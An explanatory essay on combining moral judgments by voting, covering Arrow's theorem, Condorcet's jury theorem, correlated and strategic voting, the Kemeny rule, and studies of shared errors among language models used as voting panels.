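# Combining moral judgments by voting, and voting as an estimate of the truth

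## What does it mean to combine moral views by voting?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that combine many people's rankings or judgments into one. Most work concerns elections and economic policy, but the same mathematics applies when people rank options by how right they are. The voters may be citizens, members of an ethics committee, imaginary judges with perfect information, or rival moral theories that one person cannot decide between.

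Amartya Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) traces social choice theory to French mathematicians, among them Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote on voting in 1781, and the Marquis de Condorcet, whose essay on majority decisions appeared in 1785. Condorcet treated each voter as someone who is looking for a correct answer and may get it wrong. Votes are then like readings from imperfect instruments, and a good voting rule recovers the answer from them. This picture fits a jury well, since the defendant either did it or didn't, but it fits badly when two groups of voters want different things. Whether it fits moral votes depends on whether moral disagreement is error about a truth or a conflict that needs a fair settlement.

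### One committee, three rules

An invented case can introduce most of the tools. A hospital has too little of a drug for everyone who needs it, and an ethics committee of 13 has to rank three ways of allocating it. Option *a* gives the drug to the patients it is likely to help most, option *b* gives it to the sickest, and option *c* holds a lottery. The members rank them as follows.

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
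|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 5 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 2 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

This table is a profile, a list of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule is a procedure that turns any profile into a winner, a set of tied winners or a collective ranking. It has to work for every profile because a committee normally adopts its rule before it knows what its members will think.

The plurality rule elects the option with the most first places. Here that is *a*, with six against five for *b* and two for *c*. Because the rest of each ballot doesn't count, plurality can elect an option that most voters put last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which 34% of voters put the winner first and the other 66% put it last, but split their first places evenly between two rivals.

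The Borda count uses the whole ballot. An option gets one point for each option ranked below it, so with three options a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Option *b* collects ten points from the five members who put it first and six from the six who put it second, which makes 16. Option *a* gets 14 and *c* gets 9, so *b* wins. (Some authors award three, two and one points instead. That adds 13 to every total here and changes nothing.)

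Condorcet's preferred method was to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. Suppose each member of a 13-person committee has a coherent ranking of three options. Eight members rank *a* above *b*, and eleven rank *b* above *c*, yet seven rank *c* above *a*. The committee as a whole then has no coherent ranking, because majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. This is called a majority cycle.

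In practice, when there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome without any member changing a vote. If the chair puts *a* against *b* first and then the winner against *c*, the lottery (*c*) wins, although only two of the 13 members ranked it first. If the chair starts with *b* against *c*, *a* wins, and if the chair starts with *c* against *a*, *b* wins.

### Arrow's theorem

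So the same 13 opinions yield *a* under plurality, *b* under Borda, and no stable answer under pairwise majority voting. It is natural to hope that some cleverer rule avoids the defects of all three. Borda, Condorcet and their successors looked for one by taking particular rules and studying their properties. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow went the other way round. He wrote down conditions that a rule for producing a collective ranking might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them all. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

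- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a result whatever rankings the members turn out to hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- Nondictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences become the committee's whatever everyone else thinks.
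- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering, which it fails in the committee's cycle. Arrow's theorem extends Condorcet's discovery beyond majority voting, since any rule that always produces a complete ranking, with or without ties, must break at least one of the other four conditions.

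The Borda count violates independence. Suppose three of the five members who ranked the options *b*, *c*, *a* swap their last two, giving *b*, *a*, *c*. Option *a* rises to 17 points while *b* stays at 16, so *a* now wins, even though nobody has changed how they rank *a* against *b*. Plurality also violates independence. It violates weak Pareto too, because it ties any two options that nobody ranks first, even if everybody thinks one of them is better than the other.

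Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after polling. What voters thought of the dead candidate, he argued, should not affect the choice among the living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem finds that the example does not bear on independence, since the condition compares two different sets of opinions about the same options, and nobody's opinions change when a candidate dies. For moral rankings, there are reasons both for and against breaking independence. A member who ranks the lottery between *b* and *a* may see a wide moral gap between them, which the Borda count reflects. Or the lottery may just happen to fall there, in which case the extra point is an accident of which options were put to the vote.

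Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes options less the further they lie to either side of a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. The drug committee does not meet Black's condition, because under it no voter ranks the middle of three options last, and each of *a*, *b* and *c* is ranked last by some member. Some theorists hope that discussion leads people to see a question along one shared dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice reports evidence from deliberative opinion polls that is consistent with this, but calls for more.

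The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Sen was much less alarmed. He reasoned that theorists single out one rule by adding conditions until only that rule meets them all, so an impossibility result is always just one condition away. The useful work is to ask which conditions are reasonable for the problem at hand. Sen also pointed out that Arrow's conditions allow the rule to use only rankings. If the rule can also use comparisons of how well off different people would be, some rules meet the remaining conditions. But adding these comparisons suits some kinds of ranking much better than others.

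### Interests and judgments

Arrow's proof holds whatever the rankings represent, whether that is what a person wants, what would be good for her, or what she thinks is just. Arrow let a person's ranking reflect both private tastes and socially directed values. Gilardone and Baujard (2013) recount in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* that Sen objected in 1977 to using one framework for every social choice problem, and held that Arrow's was inadequate for aggregating interests.

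The reason is easier to see if the committee is replaced by 13 patients, each of whom ranks the three options by his or her own prospects. Their rankings now reflect their interests. Combining them fairly requires knowing how much each patient stands to gain or lose, which the rankings don't show. A patient who will die without the drug and one who will recover a week later without it may both rank *a* above *b*. It would also be wrong to leave out a patient too ill to fill in the form. Sen thought voting altogether unsuitable as a measure of social welfare both because it lacks these comparisons and because some people don't vote. In the same passage he called it entirely natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions.

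The ethics committee is answering another kind of question. Its members say what the hospital ought to do, and a member whose father would get the drug under *b* may still rank *a* first. A ranking of this sort, by how right or good the options are as opposed to how well they serve the person ranking them, is a moral preference. The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, marks the difference by the filter that each kind of preference has to pass before a theorist may use it. A preference is evidence of someone's well-being only if it is self-interested, Adler suggests, while a moral preference has to be impartial. (His own concern is with the preferences of idealised judges, which on some theories constitute the moral facts.)

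A moral preference counts as a judgment because it is a view on a question that all the members share. Committee members who disagree about whether the sickest should come first at least seem to contradict each other, whereas two patients who both want the last dose are in conflict, but neither has to think the other is mistaken.

How votes should be weighted depends on whether the aim is to serve interests or to collect judgments. If the aim is to serve interests, people with more at stake have a claim to more weight. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that, in a choice between two options, total benefit is greatest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. If the aim is to collect judgments, a large personal stake is closer to a reason for abstaining. Cycles may also be more likely when people vote on their interests. Sen observed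 that when people divide a cake and each cares only about their own slice, majority voting tends to be thoroughly inconsistent, because for any division some majority can do better by taking from the rest. He expected more coherence where voters share general attitudes to values such as equity, but sincere moral views can also produce cycles, as the drug committee example shows.

Real ballots are not labeled as one kind or the other, and a person's moral judgment may depend on her situation. Gilardone and Baujard take the idea of a positional judgment from Sen's later philosophy. Such a judgment reflects the situation of the person judging but is not merely a matter of taste. Sen's example is the difference between committing a murder and failing to prevent someone else's. An outside observer might rate the two the same, but the person involved cannot. On the committee, a doctor who will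 have to turn patients away might reasonably see the lottery differently from an administrator who will not. Gilardone and Baujard conclude that judgments shift as people learn more and hear from others, so a theory that begins with the finished profile leaves out an important part of the process. That seems right, but the committee still has to count its members' votes after the discussion.

### Right or fair?

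Even if all 13 ballots record sincere moral judgments, people can still disagree about what the count is for. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe two pure positions. On the epistemic view, some answer is correct independently of the vote, the votes are evidence about it, and the best rule is the one most likely to select it. On the procedural view, there is no such independent answer, and an outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. Many people hold a mixture of the two.

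With only two options, the dispute makes little difference to the choice of rule, since almost everybody recommends majority voting. On the procedural side, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. On the epistemic side, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three options this agreement ends, and the drug committee's cycle is an example.

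Someone who takes the epistemic view can say that the committee has made a mistake. A true ranking of the three options cannot run in a circle, so at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. If the members are all somewhat better than chance at comparing any two options, the 11 to 2 vote is much stronger evidence than the 7 to 6 vote, which is hardly evidence at all. The 7 to 6 verdict that *c* is better than *a* is therefore the most suspect. Dropping it leaves the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons by voters, gives the same result. The Borda winner, however, was *b*. To choose between the Kemeny and Borda results, someone who takes the epistemic view needs an account of how voters make mistakes.

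For a proceduralist, no majority is mistaken, so telling the seven members who rank *c* above *a* that theirs was the majority most likely to be in error does not answer their complaint. The hospital owes them a rule that gave their views the same chance to count as everyone else's and did not leave the result to the chair's choice of agenda. Many proceduralists since Borda have also wanted a rule that responds to all the preferences of all the voters, which is a reason against using plurality. If the committee adopted the Borda count in advance for reasons like these, then on this view *b* is the right outcome because it won, and it makes no sense to add that *a* might have been the correct answer.

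The two views also differ on how much weight each vote should get. Suppose two members have a much better record than the rest on moral questions of this kind, if anyone could establish such a thing. On the epistemic view, this is a reason to give their votes more weight, but a proceduralist who insists on treating all voters alike must refuse. If the members were worse than chance, the epistemic view would favor doing the opposite of what the majority chose, while the procedural case for following the majority would not change.

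Calling moral preferences judgments therefore does not establish the epistemic view. A judgment can be sincere, impartial and carefully reasoned even if there is no independent fact for it to match, and people who do believe in such a fact may still want a fair procedure because they cannot agree on who has found it. This question matters less to the choice of rule when there are many voters. In List and Goodin's calculations, the common rules find the correct option about equally often once there are more than about 50 voters, so a large electorate can choose its rule for fairness without losing much accuracy, but a committee of 13 is well below that size.

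## When is a majority likely to be right?

Suppose the hospital drops the lottery, so that the committee's 13 members only decide whether the drug goes to the patients it is likely to help most or to the sickest. Suppose also that one of these answers is correct, which is a large assumption for a moral question. A voter's competence is her probability of choosing the correct answer. If every member has a competence of 0.6 and errs independently of the others, the majority will be right about 77% of the time.

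If three committee members are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right with probability 0.648. It does better than a single member because each member errs 40% of the time, but two or more err on the same question only 35.2% of the time.

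Condorcet's jury theorem makes this general. It concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two options by majority, and it has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half.
- Independence: learning that some voters are right or wrong does not change the probability that any other voter is right.

Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

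To see why the probability rises, suppose two voters join the group. They can change the result only if the existing voters were split by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the losing option. Two wrong newcomers make the result wrong if the correct option was one vote ahead, and two right newcomers correct the result if that option was one vote behind. With 2*m* + 1 existing voters, the probability that the newcomers correct the result minus the probability that they make it wrong is C(2*m* + 1, *m*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m* + 1) × (2*p* − 1), where C(2*m* + 1, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of 2*m* + 1. This difference is positive whenever *p* is between one half and 1.

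The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter scores 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one, the average of *n* scores is the share of voters who are right. This share has expected value *p* and, because the votes are independent, variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The majority is wrong only if the share is below one half, and so more than *p* − 1/2 below its expected value. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity is far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(*p* − 1/2)²). This bound shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the probability of a correct majority goes to 1.

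If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the bound on the majority's chance of error is 99/*n*, which is far higher than the actual chance. The majority is right about 85% of the time with 100 voters and more than 99% of the time with 600, about the size of a large parliament.

But the same proof, with "right" and "wrong" swapped, shows that the majority in a large group is almost always wrong if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 0.45 chance of being right, the majority of 600 voters is right less than 1% of the time. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, calls jury theorems two-edged for this reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, reply that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who becomes aware of it can become competent by reversing all her judgments. This is less reassuring for an ethics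 committee than for a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether she was right, because committee members seldom learn which answer was correct.

### Unequal voters and more than two options

Real voters differ in competence. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty if average competence settles above one half, even if many members do worse than chance. But adding voters does not always make the majority more accurate. If two voters with a competence of 0.6 join a single expert with 0.9, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two can outvote the expert. Jacob Paroush showed in 1998 that if each new voter is worse than the last, and competence falls toward one half fast enough, the majority of a huge group can end up no better than a coin toss.

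If the voters' competences are known, their votes should be weighted accordingly. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. By Bayes' rule, a vote from someone with competence *p* multiplies the odds that her option is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*). The expert's vote multiplies them by 9 and each of the others' by 1.5, so six of the others outweigh the expert (1.5⁶ is about 11.4) but five do not (1.5⁵ is about 7.6). The best rule therefore weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives a negative weight to a voter who is worse than chance. This rule is the same as simple majority voting when everyone is equally competent and better than chance.

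A committee rarely knows how competent its members are. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that this is a reason not to exclude people thought to be incompetent, because they could rightly object to being ruled by others when nobody can establish their incompetence beyond reasonable doubt. There is also a statistical reason to favor large groups. If every potential voter is better than chance and a lottery picks who votes, larger groups are again more reliable, because the least competent members are no longer added last.

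With more than two options, a large electorate can be likely to choose correctly even if each voter's competence is well below one half. List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for plurality voting in which each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner and, again by the law of large numbers, its probability of winning goes to 1 as the electorate grows. If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the vote shares in a large electorate will be close to those figures, and the correct option will come first.

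Getting there can take a lot of voters. In List and Goodin's calculations for this case, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, about 60% with 51 and 96.5% with 1,001. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even 1,001 voters find the correct option only 49% of the time. For a committee it is the first of these figures that matters. The correct option is the likeliest winner among 11 voters, but more often than not it loses or ties. (All this concerns only which option comes first. Recovering a whole ranking is a harder problem.)

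Estlund pointed out that competence also depends on how the options are drawn up. Suppose the committee must choose between one detailed scoring system for finding the sickest patients and "anything else". Even if that exact system is correct, most members might not recognize it, so their competence in that case could be far below one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstates the problem, because it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other. Such a specific option is seldom correct, so members who tend to reject it will still be right most of the time.

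### Why a secret ballot is not enough

So far the voters have been independent. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this, although it stops voters from copying each other. Suppose 13 members never speak to each other and vote in sealed envelopes, but have all read the same report on the drug trial. If the report is misleading, it will mislead all of them. The report is a common cause of their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also counts shared concepts and methods as common causes, along with a hot or noisy room, which can make every juror careless at once.

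The correct answer itself can play this role. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that if guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent.

A common cause of error, such as misleading evidence that all the voters share, can limit how often a majority is right. Suppose the shared evidence is good with probability 0.8, and each voter is then right with probability 0.7. Otherwise the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. Given the evidence, the voters err independently. A single voter is right 62% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If 101 voters of that competence were fully independent, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. Here it is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a committee of 13, and adding more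 voters cannot raise it further. The majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right when the evidence is good and wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time.

The size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right either. In this example, about 70% of a huge electorate will vote for the same option whether the evidence is good or misleading, so a 70–30 split still leaves a one in five chance that the majority is wrong. With a thousand independent voters, the same split would make the majority almost certainly right.

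Even a weak correlation between voters can produce this. In the example, the correlation between any two voters is only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means that whether one voter is right is unrelated to whether the other is, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together.

Voters may also influence each other directly. Some influence is harmless, as long as the voters can still outvote the errors they share. Philip Boland and colleagues studied a group with one opinion leader, whom each of the others follows with some fixed probability and otherwise ignores. If that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each voter's competence, more than half the votes in a large group will almost certainly be right even when the leader is wrong. At a competence of 0.6, this means each voter can follow the leader just under one time in six.

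### Independence against competence

Treating the two kinds of evidence separately does not rescue the theorem. When the evidence is good, votes are independent and competence is 0.7, so both premises hold. When it is misleading, votes are still independent but competence is only 0.3, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Across all cases together, competence is 0.62, but the votes are correlated, so the independence premise fails.

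Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that this is the normal situation. Votes are independent only relative to a description of the problem that fixes the evidence and everything else the voters have in common. But some problems described this fully will fool almost everybody, such as the trial of an innocent man who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. It is reasonable to think that jurors are right more often than not across trials in general, but not to think so for that trial.

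Shared evidence may not limit a majority's accuracy if every new voter brings new evidence, as when many doctors each run their own test on a patient. Even then, something unusual about the patient could make all the tests misleading. But members of an electorate or an ethics committee mostly interpret the same facts, so new members bring more interpretations but little new evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by keeping the full description and requiring less competence. Their competence-sensitive jury theorem allows voters to be incompetent on some problems, as long as they have what they call a tendency to competence. A problem on which competence is 0.7 must be at least as probable as one on which it is 0.3, and the same must hold for every other pair of levels equally far above and below 0.5. If votes are also independent once the problem is fixed, larger groups are still more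 reliable, but their probability of being right approaches a limit that is normally below 1. The limit is the probability of a problem on which voters do better than chance, plus half the probability of one on which they do exactly as well as chance.

The earlier example shows why the theorem works. Let *M* be the probability that the majority is right when competence is 0.7. By symmetry, the majority is right with probability 1 − *M* when competence is 0.3. Its overall probability of being right is therefore 0.8*M* + 0.2(1 − *M*), or 0.2 + 0.6*M*. As the group grows, *M* rises toward 1 and the total rises toward 0.8. The same reasoning applies to any two competence levels that sum to 1, if the higher level is at least as probable as the lower.

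Tendency to competence requires more than being right most of the time. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.9 on 45% of problems and 0.45 on the other 55%. A randomly chosen voter is right about 65% of the time, but the majority in a huge electorate is right only 45% of the time, because it gets the other 55% of problems wrong. Whether real electorates have a tendency to competence is an empirical question. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect it because they think the evidence in most court cases is mainly sound, which is plausible, but they do not document it.

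The weaker theorem changes the case for discussion. John Rawls and others thought jury theorems hardly applied to democracies, because people talk to each other before voting and so lose their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that whatever people learn from each other becomes part of the shared evidence, which the theorem already allows for. Discussion then helps if it makes voters competent on more problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, it can usually be expected to do so, but groups also spread misleading evidence and follow bad opinion leaders. Hawthorne recommends that people debate in public and then vote their own best judgment instead of following a faction. That limits the harm from opinion leaders, but not the harm from a flawed report that everyone has read.

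### Voting against one's own evidence

The theorem assumes that people vote sincerely, that is, for whatever their evidence supports. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that it can be irrational for everyone to vote sincerely even when they all want the correct outcome.

The reason is that a vote affects the outcome only in certain situations, and those situations carry information of their own. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a jury of 11 that decides by majority. Suppose a juror's private evidence points to guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten are split five to five. If they have all voted on their own evidence, then six pieces of evidence point to guilt and five to innocence. That is close to a tie and probably not enough to convict anyone, so she should vote to acquit. (If the two errors were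 equally bad and the two verdicts equally likely at the outset, six to five would be enough, and she could simply vote on her evidence.)

A juror has a stronger reason to vote against her own evidence when conviction has to be unanimous. Suppose 12 jurors each have private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A juror whose evidence points to innocence can affect the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If those 11 are voting on their evidence, the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1 even after she counts her own evidence, so she should vote to convict.

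If every juror reasoned like this, they would convict every defendant. Their votes would then carry no information, and the argument would no longer hold. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that in equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict only some of the time. They found that the unanimity rule can make both kinds of error common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict the innocent.

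With the 12 jurors above, if both errors are equally bad, jurors in the model who have evidence of innocence vote to convict about 82% of the time. The unanimous jury then convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. With three jurors, it would convict 14% of the innocent. A jury of 11 that votes sincerely and decides by majority makes each kind of error only about 8% of the time. The problem is specific to unanimity, because under any rule that requires a fixed smaller share of the votes, the model's juries become almost infallible as they grow.

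So strategic voting does not refute the jury theorem in general. If voters share a goal and sincere voting would make a large group reliable, then some equilibrium also makes it reliable. But that equilibrium may not be the one where everyone votes sincerely, and voters may not coordinate on it.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether people reason this way. It put subjects in groups of three or six, gave them private evidence, and varied the voting rule and whether they could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. The simple model also leaves out mistrials and discussion before the vote, both of which real juries can have. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added them and found general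 conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium after all. In those equilibria, unanimity is the best rule.

Another reply is that people care about voting honestly as well as about the outcome. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for honesty will outweigh any strategic reason to vote otherwise. This reply is weaker for a committee. If 13 independent members each have a competence of 0.6, any one member's 12 colleagues will split evenly about 18% of the time, so a member who wants the right outcome has reason to consider what a tie would mean.

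### How correlated are errors in practice?

To measure shared errors, researchers need the same voters to answer many questions with known answers. Much of the recent work uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because engineers often combine several models' answers by majority vote, hoping the mistakes will cancel out.

Language models often make the same errors, so voting mostly doesn't cancel them out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

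Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. For the nine models this gives 2.2, and at the same correlation no number of models could exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

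The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent voters. Weighting the models by accuracy made almost no difference, since it cannot correct an error that nearly all of them make.

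The "correct" answers in this test were the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. This weakens Kohli's finding that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the models. Forecasting gives a fairer comparison, because the correct answer is what actually happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites earlier work that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Even the human figures are about as high as the 0.11 that capped the majority at 80% in the example above, although the cap depends on the pattern of shared errors as well as the average correlation.

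Newer models make fewer errors but still share them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their majority 93%. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A larger panel that included weaker models had more varied errors, but its majority was right slightly less often than the majority of those three, so more independent errors do not always make up for lower competence.

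Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the ceiling on a majority's accuracy. In their model, each voter's judgment combines a component shared by all the voters with individual random error. In a very large group the individual errors average out but the shared component remains, so the majority is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ). Here *p* is each voter's competence, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments (not between the right-or-wrong scores, which is usually lower). For freely available models from different families, they measured an average ρ of about 0.6. With a competence of 0.8, the ceiling is then 86%. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less, because its answers are so nearly identical that a majority of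 three is barely more accurate than a single answer.

Discussion may improve a group's answers more than extra votes do. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports an experiment in which three small models from different companies discussed questions before answering, on tasks that ranged from estimating a physical quantity to forecasting. Their pooled answers were better than those produced by combining answers given without discussion, and the individual models' judgments also improved.

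## Which voting rule best estimates a true ranking?

With the lottery back on the ballot, the hospital's 13 committee members have three options to rank, and their majorities form a cycle. Condorcet thought that votes like these could still point to a correct ranking. To find it he needed a noise model, which states how probable each possible vote is, given the correct answer. His model makes three assumptions:

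- Truth: there is a true ranking of the options.
- Accuracy: for any two options, every voter has the same probability *p* of putting them in the true order, and *p* is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one comparison is right does not change the probability that another is right, even if the same voter makes both.

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, applies the model to voters who compare three ways of cutting crime: more police, longer sentences, and training for ex-convicts. If they all want the largest reduction per dollar, there is a fact about which policy achieves it, and their votes are estimates of that fact. The ethics committee has no such agreed measure, so applying the model to its votes depends much more on the assumption that there is a true ranking.

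### The Kemeny rule as an estimate

If the true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, the probability that exactly 8 of the 13 members put *a* above *b* is C(13, 8) × *p*⁸ × (1 − *p*)⁵. The probability of exactly 11 votes for *b* over *c* is C(13, 11) × *p*¹¹ × (1 − *p*)², and the probability of exactly 6 votes for *a* over *c* is C(13, 6) × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁷. The probability of all three results together is the product of these probabilities.

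If the true ranking had *b* above *a* instead, the factor for that pair would be C(13, 5) × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁸. But C(13, 5) equals C(13, 8), since choosing 5 members to include is the same as choosing 8 to leave out. These counts are therefore the same for all six possible rankings and make no difference to the comparison between them. For *a*, *b*, *c* that leaves *p*²⁵ × (1 − *p*)¹⁴, and in general:

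P(votes | true ranking) ∝ *p*^(agreements) × (1 − *p*)^(disagreements)

An agreement is one voter putting one pair of options in the same order as the ranking being tested. The 13 committee members each compare three pairs, so the total is fixed at 39 comparisons, and each extra agreement replaces a factor of 1 − *p* in the likelihood with a factor of *p*. This multiplies the likelihood by *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is greater than 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable, so it is the ranking with the most agreements, whatever the exact value of *p*. The Kemeny rule chooses this ranking. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959 for other reasons, and Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, identified it as the correct solution to Condorcet's problem.

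| Ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Probability if *p* = 0.52 | Probability if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 25 | 14 | 24.6% | 55.0% |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 23 | 16 | 21.0% | 24.5% |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 22 | 17 | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 17 | 22 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 16 | 23 | 12.0% | 1.4% |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 14 | 25 | 10.2% | 0.6% |

The last two columns assume that all six rankings were equally probable before the vote. The Kemeny ranking is the most probable in both, but if the members are only slightly better than chance, it is about three times as likely to be wrong as right.

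### Where Condorcet's instructions fail

With three options there is a shortcut, which Condorcet found. If the majorities form a cycle, dropping the smallest one gives the Kemeny ranking. For more options he told his readers to keep deleting the comparisons with the smallest majorities until no cycle was left. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, show what goes wrong. In their example 25 voters compare four options, here labeled *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, with these results:

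- *y* beats *z* by 18 to 7
- *w* beats *z* by 17 to 8
- *x* beats *y* by 16 to 9
- *w* beats *y* by 15 to 10
- *z* beats *x* by 14 to 11
- *x* beats *w* by 13 to 12

Deleting the smallest majority, *x* over *w*, leaves a cycle among *x*, *y* and *z*. Deleting the next smallest, *z* over *x*, removes that cycle, but the remaining majorities don't determine whether *w* or *x* belongs at the top.

Perhaps Condorcet meant that we should reverse the weakest majorities. That gives a complete ranking, *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, which agrees with 89 of the voters' 150 comparisons, but the ranking *x*, *w*, *y*, *z* agrees with 90. Reversing *z* over *x* would have broken every cycle. Reversing *x* over *w* as well was unnecessary, and it lost one agreement and changed the winner. One extra agreement is only slim evidence for the better ranking, making it *r* times as likely, or 1.5 times if *p* is 0.6.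 The Victorian mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that the "obscurity and self-contradiction" of Condorcet's text were worse than anything else he had read.

### The Kemeny rule as a compromise

Kemeny wanted a ranking that best represents a set of conflicting opinions, whether or not any of them is true. He measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots is a kind of median, and it also has the most agreements with them.

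Young prefers this median to the corresponding mean, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances and so gives extreme ballots more influence. In one of his examples, 21 of 41 voters submit the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, but the mean ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*.

The Kemeny rule also satisfies part of Arrow's independence condition. If some options sit next to each other in the Kemeny ranking, their order stays the same when all the options above and below them are removed. Young gives an example with 100 voters in which adding three weak options to three strong ones reverses the Borda order of the strong ones, from *b*, *a*, *c* to *c*, *a*, *b*. The Kemeny rule ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* in both cases. According to Young, the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that has this property, treats all voters equally and all options equally, ranks one option above another whenever every voter does,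 and keeps the same ranking when two groups that each reached it are merged.

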